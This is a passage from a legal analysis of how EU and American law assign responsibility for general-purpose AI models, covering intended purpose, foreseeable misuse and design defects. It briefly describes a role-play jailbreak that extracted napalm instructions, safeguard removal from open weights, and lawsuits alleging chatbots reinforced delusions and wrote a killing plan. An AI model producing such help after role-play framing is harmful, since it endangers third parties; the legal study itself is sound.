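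A provider could still serve part of these markets. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems from the high-risk category if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't profile people. Freshfields cites an example from the guidelines, a program that writes job descriptions from details a recruiter has already set. A provider could therefore advertise its chatbot for writing job descriptions and rule out using it to rank applicants. Requiring a person to approve each ranking would not be enough to avoid the high-risk category, because human review doesn't change what the system is for.

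### The dispute over excluding uses

BSA, an association of companies that sell software to businesses, thinks paragraph 12 goes too far. In its July response to the *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), it argued that this and two related paragraphs would in effect eliminate general-purpose systems as a category. *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA's September position paper, adds that a general-purpose system can by nature do many high-risk tasks and that no provider can technically block all of them. If a provider has to prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, BSA argues, the Commission has replaced a test of intended purpose with a test of capability.

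BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses, and to take account of contract terms and usage policies that limit high-risk uses. It would also place responsibility on the business customer that chooses to use a general tool for a high-risk purpose. Article 25 of the Act already makes some of these customers responsible as providers.

*General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, by abeldantas, defends the draft and calls the industry's reading a straw man. Abeldantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative and is a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission technical advice. Abeldantas argues that paragraph 12 doesn't make every capable model high-risk, since a provider can stay out of the category by genuinely limiting the uses, and that providers know how to do this because they have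 already trained ChatGPT to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. A provider that doesn't want to limit its system can comply with the high-risk rules, or argue openly that a particular use, such as marking students' work, should not be on the list.

abeldantas has the better argument about the wording. Paragraph 12 is mainly about how a provider presents its system, and it doesn't require the provider to make high-risk uses impossible. But BSA is right that the sentence it wants to delete causes confusion. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. If the Commission treats foreseeable use as a sign of what the provider intended, the two concepts become harder to tell apart. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, has also asked for a clearer distinction between them. The Commission would lose little by deleting the sentence, because the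 one before it already sets out the test.

The comparison with bombs is imperfect because a model can usually recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from the words alone, but may have no way to tell why someone wants two CVs compared. The request could come from an employer choosing whom to interview or from a student deciding which version of their own CV to send. Even with bombs, users have found ways round the refusals. Boine and Rolnick mention one who got a recipe for napalm by asking ChatGPT to talk like a late grandmother who had been a chemical engineer.

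A provider that hosts its model can also, for instance, look for accounts that upload hundreds of CVs and suspend them. The developer of an open-weight model can write the exclusion into the licence and the documentation, but can do little to enforce it. That may well be enough under paragraph 12, because the test depends so heavily on documents. Developers of open-weight models could then pass the test easily while doing little to protect job applicants. abeldantas notes that the Act doesn't settle whether to treat open-weight models differently.

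### The status of the draft and the later deadlines

The guidelines still appear to be a draft as of early December 2026, though the consultation closed on 23 July. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported similar complaints from other business groups. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, warned that several of the draft's examples could lead authorities to apply the law inconsistently, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Paragraph 12 could still change before then.

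Even the final guidelines will not bind anyone, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them would need a well-documented reason.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gave providers more time. It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard, on quality management for AI providers, had appeared by then. AI standards would specify what to test for each purpose, as the separate road and dam standards do for geotextiles, so providers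 still lack much of that detail.

The rules cover systems already on the market when they begin to apply only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. The draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, and BSA has asked the Commission to move it to December 2027. Whatever the date, this rule could favour a system built on unchanged downloaded weights over a hosted system that its provider keeps redesigning.

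### Medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot

Intended purpose is hard to apply to medical devices because the same answer can be ordinary information or the output of a regulated device, depending on what the provider said the software was for. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for general use and makes no medical claims. A user types that a friend has collapsed and is barely breathing, and the chatbot names a likely cause and tells the user which drug to give.

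Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how readily general-purpose models produce output like that of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any such model to support clinical decisions. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 scenarios from five medical fields, including cardiology and psychiatry, and instructed both models to keep to the FDA's criteria for software that does not count as a device. Every answer about preventive care met the criteria. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like, giving specific diagnoses or treatments. When the researchers posed as a desperate intern who needed help with a patient, between 36% and 80% of the answers were device-like, depending on the model and the instructions.

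The researchers judged the device-like advice medically appropriate, although some of it, such as giving antibiotics through a vein, was suitable only for trained staff. A model that refused to help in an emergency might do more harm than one that gave device-like advice. The study used only a few scenarios and two models that are now old, but it suggests that written instructions are an unreliable way to exclude a use. A provider that trained its model to refuse might have more success than the researchers, who only gave the models instructions.

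The study measured what the models wrote, but the law depends mainly on what their providers intended. American law defines a device by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA can infer that use from a company's claims, the product's design and how the company distributes it. It can therefore consider more than the documents listed in the AI Act. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose fitness wristband estimated the wearer's blood pressure. Whoop called this a wellness feature. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of the company's disclaimers.

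By that reasoning, a chatbot that diagnoses heart attacks could be a device even if its provider denied any medical purpose. But the FDA has since become more permissive. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on wellness products to allow some blood pressure features. It also revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, provided that the health professionals it advises can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA now also tolerates some software that gives a professional only one recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate.

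The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. A chatbot used by the public therefore stays outside device law only if it has no medical intended use. In practice, the FDA seems unlikely at present to act against a provider that makes no medical claims.

It is already hard to separate general-purpose products from those intended for a specific use. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and ask about test results. OpenAI said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The feature was not available in the EU at launch.

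EU medical device law gives even more weight to the manufacturer's words. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 covers software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. It defines that purpose by what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. Recital 19 adds that software for general purposes is not a medical device, even when used in a healthcare setting.

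The EU Court of Justice took a similar view of hardware in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), under the previous law. BioSemi sold equipment that recorded the electrical activity of the human brain, and said it was not for medical use. A competitor argued that BioSemi needed to certify it as a medical device. The Court disagreed, because a product needs that certification only if its manufacturer intended it for medical purposes. A chatbot provider that makes no medical claims has at least as good an argument, even if its chatbot regularly answers medical questions.

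A provider that claimed a medical purpose would face much stricter requirements. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body has to assess it before sale. It is in the highest class, III, if a wrong decision could cause death. (In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device rules, including those on classifying software.) Two companies could therefore sell chatbots that run on identical weights and give identical advice, and only the one that claimed a medical purpose would need clinical evidence. This gives providers a reason to say as little as possible about a use they know is common.

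Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would only partly remove that incentive, because it interprets the AI Act, and the device regulation has its own definition of intended purpose. Broad marketing alone would therefore not make a chatbot a medical device, and the AI Act's route for regulated products doesn't apply without that status. A chatbot sold for every task could still be high-risk under Annex III, which lists systems for triaging emergency patients, because a hospital might use it to decide whom to treat first. Yet it would probably not need any medical assessment before telling someone at home that their chest pain can wait until morning.

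## Foreseeable use and misuse

The law requires a maker to consider foreseeable uses of its product, meaning those it could reasonably expect, including some it has advised against. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair maker could still be liable if the seat gave way, even if it had printed "for sitting only" on the label. But people can use a chatbot to attempt almost any task, so its provider could expect almost any use.

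### The European tests

When a court decides whether a product is defective under the 2024 Directive, Article 7(2)(b) requires it to consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The article doesn't define this, and it is only one item in an open list of circumstances. The European Parliament and Council explain it in two recitals. Recital 31 extends foreseeable use to "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as that of a machine operator who loses concentration, or of a child. Recital 46 covers three kinds of use:

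- the use that the manufacturer's information describes
- the ordinary use, given the product's design and construction
- any other use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour"

The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the AI Act's own definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is using an AI system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The behaviour can be unlawful. The term matters mainly to providers of high-risk systems, who will have to assess and reduce the risks of such misuse. It doesn't apply to bare weights, but the Act's definition of systemic risk applies to models and includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety and security.

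The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), defines a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Foreseeability also affects which products are covered, because the regulation applies to items that consumers are likely to use even if the maker didn't intend them for consumers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give the example of professional building products that end up in DIY shops. An open-weight model that a company publishes for developers but hobbyists run at home is in a similar position. The guidelines list chatbots among the products covered and include mental health risks such as anxiety and depression.

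### Whether crime counts as foreseeable use

Recital 46 could help developers a great deal. If reasonably foreseeable use includes only lawful behaviour, planning a robbery with a chatbot is not a reasonably foreseeable use, even if many people do it. A developer could also argue that a phrase should have the same meaning throughout a law.

But the recital was written to explain the narrower rule in Article 10(2)(c), under which a court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes. Since this presumption spares claimants the usual proof, lawmakers had a reason to limit it to lawful behaviour. Recital 31, which deals with defectiveness itself, excludes unreasonable misuse and doesn't mention lawfulness.

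Applying the limit everywhere would also have odd results. A court judging whether a car's brakes were good enough would have to ignore slight speeding because it is unlawful, even though it is entirely predictable. According to Recitals 32 and 55, a product can also be defective because of a security weakness that a third party exploits, and such third parties are usually criminals.

A developer's better argument is that attacking a product is different from using it to commit a crime. People expect a smart lock to keep burglars out, but they don't expect a crowbar to stop working when a burglar uses it. A court could therefore consider crimes against the product's user and disregard crimes by the user. Article 7 doesn't require that distinction, though, and the best-known chatbots, unlike crowbars, already refuse many criminal requests. The public may well be entitled to expect such refusals.

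Recital 46 probably doesn't keep criminal misuse out of the defect test, although it does limit the presumption of defect for malfunctions. That limit may not matter much, because a chatbot that produces a workable plan for a crime hasn't obviously malfunctioned. The separate presumption for breaking a mandatory safety rule doesn't require foreseeable use. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider that ignored predictable criminal misuse of a high-risk system could face that presumption.

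### Third-party misuse in American law

American courts also limit liability to what a maker could foresee. Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025), a supplier is not liable if the injury came from a misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* explains that the third Restatement requires a maker to design for foreseeable misuse and modification as well as proper use, and to warn of the risks that remain.

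In California, the plaintiff must first produce evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, according to the state Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*. The maker then has to prove misuse, which is a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. In *Perez v. VAS* (2010, reproduced on Justia), a case about an industrial rewinding machine, an appeal court held that the trial judge had wrongly made the injured man prove that there was no unforeseeable misuse, though the error did not change the outcome.

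If a third party commits a crime with a product, the maker may argue that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so unexpected that the maker is no longer legally responsible. The crime alone doesn't establish this defence. For criminal and intentional acts, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to commit that type of act. For other misconduct, the council's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the third party's response to have been "highly unusual" or extraordinary.

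In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), an entertainer in a casino was wearing an oversized mask of President George Bush when someone pushed him from behind, and the weight of the mask injured his neck. The Nevada Supreme Court left it to a jury to decide whether the mask maker could have foreseen such an attack.

Stabbings are foreseeable, but courts don't normally hold the maker of an ordinary kitchen knife liable for one. Everyone knows knives are dangerous, and no alternative design would cut meat but not people. A chatbot provider can't rely on this reasoning to the same extent, because it can train its model to refuse some requests while answering others, and if it hosts the model, it may be able to detect a dangerous user.

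Several pending cases concern what a provider knew about its users. In early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful deaths (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty new ones concerned a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account before the attack, but the shooter opened another. The victims and families say OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police. The province has also sued, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to warn the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge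 mass shooting lawsuits*).

In a separate case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about someone OpenAI had already banned. But a ban shows what a provider knew about one user, and the provider knew it only because it hosts the model. The developer of downloaded weights has no accounts to review, so a claimant would have to rely on what the developer could foresee about users in general.

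### Liability shared with a third party

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, and the victim survives and sues the provider. Under Article 13(1) of the 2024 Directive, the provider owes full compensation if the chatbot was defective and the defect helped cause the injury, even though the poisoner is far more to blame. The provider can try to recover some of the money from the poisoner under national law. Article 15 prevents it from limiting its liability to the victim through its terms of use.

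Article 13(1) helps the victim only after she has established a defect and a causal link. Misuse alone doesn't make a product defective. The provider would therefore argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general tool to prevent every poisoning, or that the poisoner would have succeeded without the chatbot.

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*, California juries may assign part of the fault to a third person whose later misuse of a product was a substantial factor in the injury. If a jury assigned 80% of the fault to the poisoner, the provider would owe 20% of the compensation for pain and suffering, but it might still have to pay all the medical bills.

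Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's own fault. A man who persuades a chatbot to drop its repeated warnings and then takes a dangerous dose could lose part of his compensation. If he gave the dose to his daughter instead, her compensation would not normally be reduced.

### The dilemma

General-purpose models create a problem for all these tests. If everything a model can do is foreseeable, foreseeability no longer limits the uses its maker must plan for. But if only the uses the maker lists are foreseeable, the maker can escape liability by listing very few.

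EU law has largely ruled out the second option. Recital 46 covers ordinary use as well as the use the maker describes, and under recital 31 a maker cannot avoid liability simply by listing every possible side effect. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its assistant Copilot and an employee does so anyway. Under the Directive, banning a predictable use would not make it unforeseeable.

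The remaining problem is that the foreseeability test covers nearly everything. Some scholars accept this and argue that courts should judge foreseeability at a general level, so that an AI system's failure counts as foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted that particular failure. *Acting with AI* (2026) replies that this may establish a duty of care but doesn't show how to divide fault among the developer, the user and others. Agents make that division harder. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that existing law depends on either the user controlling the output or the maker foreseeing the uses, and that both are weaker when an agent chooses its own steps.

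*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would avoid sorting uses by protecting developers that join a private regulatory scheme from tort claims over what users do with their models. They would stay liable for harm from their own use of a model. This would make developers' costs more predictable, but victims might be able to sue only a criminal who cannot pay. The paper also suggests a weaker version, a presumption that claimants could rebut. EU countries could not adopt the full exemption for claims under the Directive, since Article 15 also forbids national laws that limit liability.

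### Frequency, severity, added ability and cost

Courts could instead keep foreseeability broad and use other factors to decide how much a maker should do about each use.

One possible test of foreseeability is how often a use appears in the provider's own records. This test is fairly objective and prevents a company from calling a common use unexpected. Even a small percentage can be a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. But the test would reward providers that don't monitor use, miss rare disasters, and work poorly for open-weight models, whose developers can't see most of the use.

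A precaution against an unlikely harm can be justified if the harm is severe enough. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947: omitting a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI and includes the cost of content filters and human oversight in B. Since a filter rarely removes a risk entirely, it is more accurate to use the reduction in probability for P. Suppose a filter costs €1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a €10 million loss from 20% to 5%. It prevents an expected loss of €1.5 million a year, which is more than it costs, so the provider should install it.

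The formula is much less useful for catastrophes. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing €100 billion in damage is an expected loss of €10 million a year. If the chance is really 1 in a million, the expected loss is only €100,000. Nobody can measure such small probabilities with much confidence, so the result may depend mostly on a guess.

Courts could also ask how much the model adds to what the user could do without it. If a library book contains the same instructions, the model may have made little difference to the harm. This argument is strong where the harm comes from information alone, but weaker if the model encourages someone or adapts a plan to their situation over weeks. The comparison also becomes more lenient over time, because later developers can point to each dangerous model already published as an alternative.

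*Unsettled Law* (2024) argues that developers are probably best placed to prevent harm from foreseeable uses, because users can rarely understand or change a model. But the burden of prevention also matters, and it includes the help that legitimate users lose. A chatbot that refuses every question about doses would deny help to nurses and worried parents as well as to people who want to harm someone.

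The Directive doesn't list these factors, but a court must consider all the circumstances, so it can take them into account. Severity and the cost of prevention seem the most useful, since a court can assess both, at least roughly, for hosted and open-weight models alike.

### Four uses compared

The grid shows how the tests apply to a hosted chatbot that its provider sells for writing and study. The chatbot's terms forbid criminal and medical use, and users must be at least 13.

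| Test | Homework help | Emotional support for a teenager | Drug-dose advice | Planning a crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 and recital 31 | Foreseeable | Foreseeable, given how young people behave | Foreseeable despite the terms | Disputed: predictable but unreasonable |
| Recital 46 | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Foreseeable for a patient | Excluded as unlawful |
| AI Act, foreseeable misuse | Not misuse, because it is the intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
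| General Product Safety Regulation | Foreseeable | Foreseeable, and mental health counts | Foreseeable | Doubtful, because the regulation protects consumers |
| American law | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Depends on whether the maker could foresee that type of crime |
| Frequency | Very high | High | High | Low |
| Severity | Usually low | Possibly fatal | Possibly fatal | Possibly many deaths |
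| What the model adds | A lot, but rarely anything dangerous | Constant attention, whose effect is hard to measure | An answer fitted to one person | Very little to a great deal |
| Cost of prevention | High compared with the harm | Moderate: age checks and a response to signs of distress | Moderate: useful answers lost | Low for open requests, high for disguised ones |

The foreseeability tests separate crime from the other uses, but they give much the same result for drug doses as for homework. Only the later rows show why a provider should take more care over a dose. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Whatever the court decides about the facts, OpenAI would struggle to argue that a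 question about medication was unforeseeable.

Teenagers may also use a chatbot differently because of how it presents itself. The General Product Safety Regulation requires a safety assessment to consider whether a product's appearance is likely to lead consumers to use it in a way it wasn't designed for. The regulation's main examples are objects that look like food or appeal to children. A study assistant that talks like a close friend arguably has a similar effect.

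A single conversation can move between use and misuse. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a personalised plan for killing him. If the allegations are true, a conversation that looked like emotional support turned into help with a crime. A provider that tested emotional support and criminal assistance separately could miss this danger.

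### Removing safeguards from published weights

People who have a model's weights can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Developers know this, and some test for it before release, so removal is foreseeable in the everyday sense. Whether it is foreseeable misuse in law is less clear. Researchers remove safeguards to study models, and doing so often breaks no law, though it may breach the licence. Under recital 46, the removal could therefore be lawful and predictable, while a crime someone later commits with the altered model could be unlawful and unpredictable. The parties would dispute which of the two acts the court should consider.

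A claimant would argue that safeguards so easily removed were inadequate from the start. The timing matters because a developer can escape liability if the defect probably arose only after release and outside its control. The developer would answer that the altered file is no longer its product. But under the Directive, where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. A developer that recorded the risk that safeguards would be removed could therefore find it harder to shift responsibility than one that left it out, although a court might treat the omission itself as evidence against the developer.

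American courts have dealt with removable safeguards on factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was injured when it went through the hole. New York's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for the design, even though there was evidence that the manufacturer knew what its customer needed the machine to do. The court held that manufacturers need not make safety features impossible to bypass. California gives manufacturers less protection, because an alteration is a complete defence there only if it was unforeseeable.

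A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that only a sophisticated jailbreak should free a developer from liability, because otherwise developers could install weak safeguards and blame whoever defeated them. If courts applied this rule to published weights, developers would lose the defence whenever their safeguards were easy to remove.

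The claimant might still lose on the design claim. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that under the third Restatement she must prove that a feasible alternative design would have prevented the accident. If no developer can yet make safeguards that people can't remove from published weights, she can only argue that the company should have kept the weights on its own servers. A court might well see that as a different business model rather than a different design.

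## What counts as a defect in a model

Even if a maker could foresee a use of its product, it is liable for harm in that use only if the product was defective. An engineer can open a kettle and compare it with one that works, but can't do the same with a set of weights. A model that gives one person dangerous advice may also give thousands of others good advice on the same subject.

### The European test and the American classes

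Under Article 7(1) of the 2024 Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Under recital 30, courts should consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular victim expected. The test concerns safety rather than usefulness, so a chatbot that writes dull poems is not defective for that reason. People who are used to chatbots inventing facts may no longer expect better, but a court could still decide that they are entitled to it.

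American law mostly sorts defects into three classes. SCOCAblog's *The Platform Is the Product* lists them as the bases of strict liability, or liability without proof of carelessness.

| Class | Basic test | Example in a kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | This unit departs from its maker's own design | A worker left one wire loose |
| Design defect | The design itself is unreasonably dangerous | No kettle in the range switches off when it boils dry |
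| Warning defect | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the danger | The leaflet doesn't mention that steam escapes from the lid |

A European court would apply the same test to all three kettles. The European Law Institute considers the single test flexible but hard to predict in most software cases, because national courts will decide almost entirely for themselves how much safety to require. Article 7(2) gives them some guidance. They must consider all the circumstances, including:

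- the product's presentation and characteristics, such as its design and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it
- when it reached the market or, if later, left the manufacturer's control
- relevant safety requirements, including on cybersecurity
- any recall or similar intervention
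- the specific needs of the intended users
- for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so

Under Recital 32, which adds to the point about learning, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This suits a system that keeps training on its users' conversations better than it suits downloaded weights, which stay the same until someone changes them. But if people discover a dangerous behaviour in those weights a year after release, the claimant hardly needs the recital, because the behaviour was there from the start.

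The European Law Institute expects intended users' needs to matter for software aimed at minors. The last item on the list is for products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms, but it could also apply to the small models that some developers publish only to screen text for dangerous content. A court would then have to take into account such a filter's failure to catch a threat. The item would not apply to a general chatbot that missed the same threat, because the chatbot was not sold for that purpose.

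### Manufacturing defects and identical copies

The third Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. For a kettle, this is often the easiest claim to prove, because the unit can be compared with its design. The claim is rarely available for weights, because copying a file reproduces every number exactly, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them. Anyone can confirm that a copy is exact with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if any number does.

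EU law can treat a product as defective without proof that the individual item is faulty. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), German health insurers sought costs connected with replacing pacemakers and implanted defibrillators after the manufacturer warned that devices of those types might fail. Nobody had proved that these particular devices were faulty. The Court of Justice held that a device can count as defective if it belongs to a series with a potential defect, because of the "abnormal potential for damage" to patients. Recital 30 now says that a court should be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital mentions life-sustaining medical devices just before it states this rule, so lawyers can argue about how far the rule applies to other goods.

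Copies of the same weights form a product series about as clearly as any products can. If one claimant proved that a model was defective because it recommended dangerous doses, another person harmed by the same version in the same way could ask the court to rely on that finding. But the finding would not extend to the model's other uses. Pacemakers in a series all do one job, but a model has many uses, and one that is defective in talking to suicidal teenagers may be safe for translating recipes.

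The rule also matters less for model weights when nothing has gone wrong yet. Pacemaker patients needed surgery to remove the risk, and the Court treated the cost of that surgery as damage, but someone with risky weights can delete them at no cost.

There are exceptions to the rule that copies are identical:

- **Corrupted copies.** If a developer's server sends out a damaged file, the file departs from the intended design in the same way as a kettle with a loose wire. A checksum will usually reveal the damage, and the model may not run at all.
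- **Compressed copies.** People often round the weights so that a model fits on a smaller computer. At half a byte per weight instead of two, a 16-gigabyte file shrinks to 4. The rounding slightly changes the model's behaviour and can weaken its safeguards. But everyone who downloads the compressed file gets the same rounding errors, so it is better to treat the file as a new series with a design of its own. Often a stranger to the developer made it.

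Even a single copy of a language model doesn't always give the same answer, because the software that runs it usually picks each word partly at random. A claimant could argue that a rare dangerous answer is like a rare dangerous kettle, because both depart from the intended design. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these are arguably the closest thing a model has to an intended design. An American claimant who won on this argument would not need to show that anyone could have built a better model.

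Courts will probably reject the argument that a model's wrong answer is a manufacturing defect. The product is the weights, not the answer, and the developer released them exactly as it intended. Accepting the argument would also turn nearly every mistake by a model into a manufacturing defect. Most claims will therefore have to allege design defects.

### Design defects

American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is easy to apply to an exploding kettle but harder to apply to a model that was released last month and can do thousands of things, because it is less clear what an ordinary consumer expects from it. Some expectations are still clear, since hardly anyone expects a homework assistant to encourage suicide.

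Courts applying the risk-utility test compare a design's risks with its benefits. Under the third Restatement, the claimant has to propose an alternative design, and the court compares the product with it. The European Law Institute notes that this Restatement has not gained widespread acceptance, and the rules vary from state to state. In California, a claimant can use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

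For a chatbot, an alternative design might involve different training data, further training to refuse some requests, a separate filter or a limit on the length of conversations. Only the first two change the weights. If the weights are public, the claimant's expert can fine-tune a copy and measure whether it is safer, but if the model is hosted, the expert needs the provider to grant access.

The comparison also requires some idea of what the product is for. In October 2023, a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, dismissed product liability claims against several social media companies, partly because the necessary functions of a social media site were too hard to define for a risk-benefit analysis. A general-purpose model has many more functions than a social media site, so the objection is stronger for models.

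In the EU, it isn't settled whether courts may compare a product's risks and benefits. English judges disagreed about this under the 1985 directive, which then applied in the United Kingdom. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held the blood defective and refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the risk. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip that broke, another judge thought a design's risks and benefits could be relevant.

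The European Law Institute says the dispute will continue until the Court of Justice resolves it. It says that, on one possible reading of Article 7, a claimant need not show that the developer could have made the software differently, only that the software poses a risk that people can reasonably expect it not to pose. That would spare her the hardest part of an American design claim. But she would not win merely by pointing to a safer competing product, because under Article 7(3) the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make another one defective.

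### A safeguard that protects some users and harms others

Suppose a woman takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a model's advice. Her expert proposes a safeguard, which is to train the model to refuse questions about doses and refer people to a pharmacist. Three groups ask such questions: patients with prescriptions, nurses checking doses at work, and parents whose children fall ill at night. The safeguard prevents injuries among the patients. But it also stops nurses from catching some mistakes, and some parents guess the dose instead. The figures are invented:

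| Who asks | Serious injuries a year without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 50 | 150 fewer |
| Nurses | 20 | 100 | 80 more |
| Parents | 30 | 130 | 100 more |
| All three | 250 | 280 | 30 more |

If the court counts only patients, the safeguard prevents 150 injuries, and the model is probably defective without it. If the court adds the nurses, the safeguard still prevents 70 injuries overall. If it also adds the parents, the safeguard causes 30 more injuries than it prevents, and the developer was right to leave it out.

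It seems fairer to count every foreseeable use, because the safeguard would change the model for everyone. The parents' questions are as foreseeable as the claimant's, though she would say that only her own use matters.

A provider that hosts the model can instead leave the safeguard out of a separate product for hospitals and put it in the public app, which patients and parents share. In the app, the safeguard prevents 150 injuries and causes 100, so the claimant would have a good case against a provider that left it out. On the same figures, the developer of open weights would escape liability because it supplies one file to all three groups and can't tell its users apart, which is an uncomfortable result.

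The claimant might do better to propose a narrower safeguard, such as training the model to refuse only people who want to change a prescribed dose. The parties would then argue about how reliably the model could identify those people.

Real figures would be much less certain than these. An injured patient may sue and leave a record, but nobody records the child who was fine because a parent got a correct answer. Courts could therefore underestimate the harm done when a model refuses to answer. If a European court declined to weigh benefits at all, the help nurses and parents get might not count, and the court would decide only whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot won't recommend a dangerous dose.

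### When an error rate is a defect

The European Law Institute points out that errors are a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software, and that the public is entitled to expect a certain level of safety, not perfect safety. One wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model is defective, but a high rate of wrong answers might. *Boston Scientific* supports this approach, since the Court based its ruling on an abnormal risk of failure rather than an actual failure.

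To apply the idea, a court needs to decide which answers to count. Law360 reports that the parents of the woman with epilepsy also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. Suppose a model answers 99.9% of medical questions correctly but gets 1 in 20 questions about how to stop taking epilepsy drugs wrong. The provider would cite the first figure and the claimant the second. The narrower group seems more informative because the people asking those questions face the same danger. But without a limit, the claimant could narrow the group to her own question, with an error rate of 100%. A court could insist on a group that a careful tester might have chosen before the accident.

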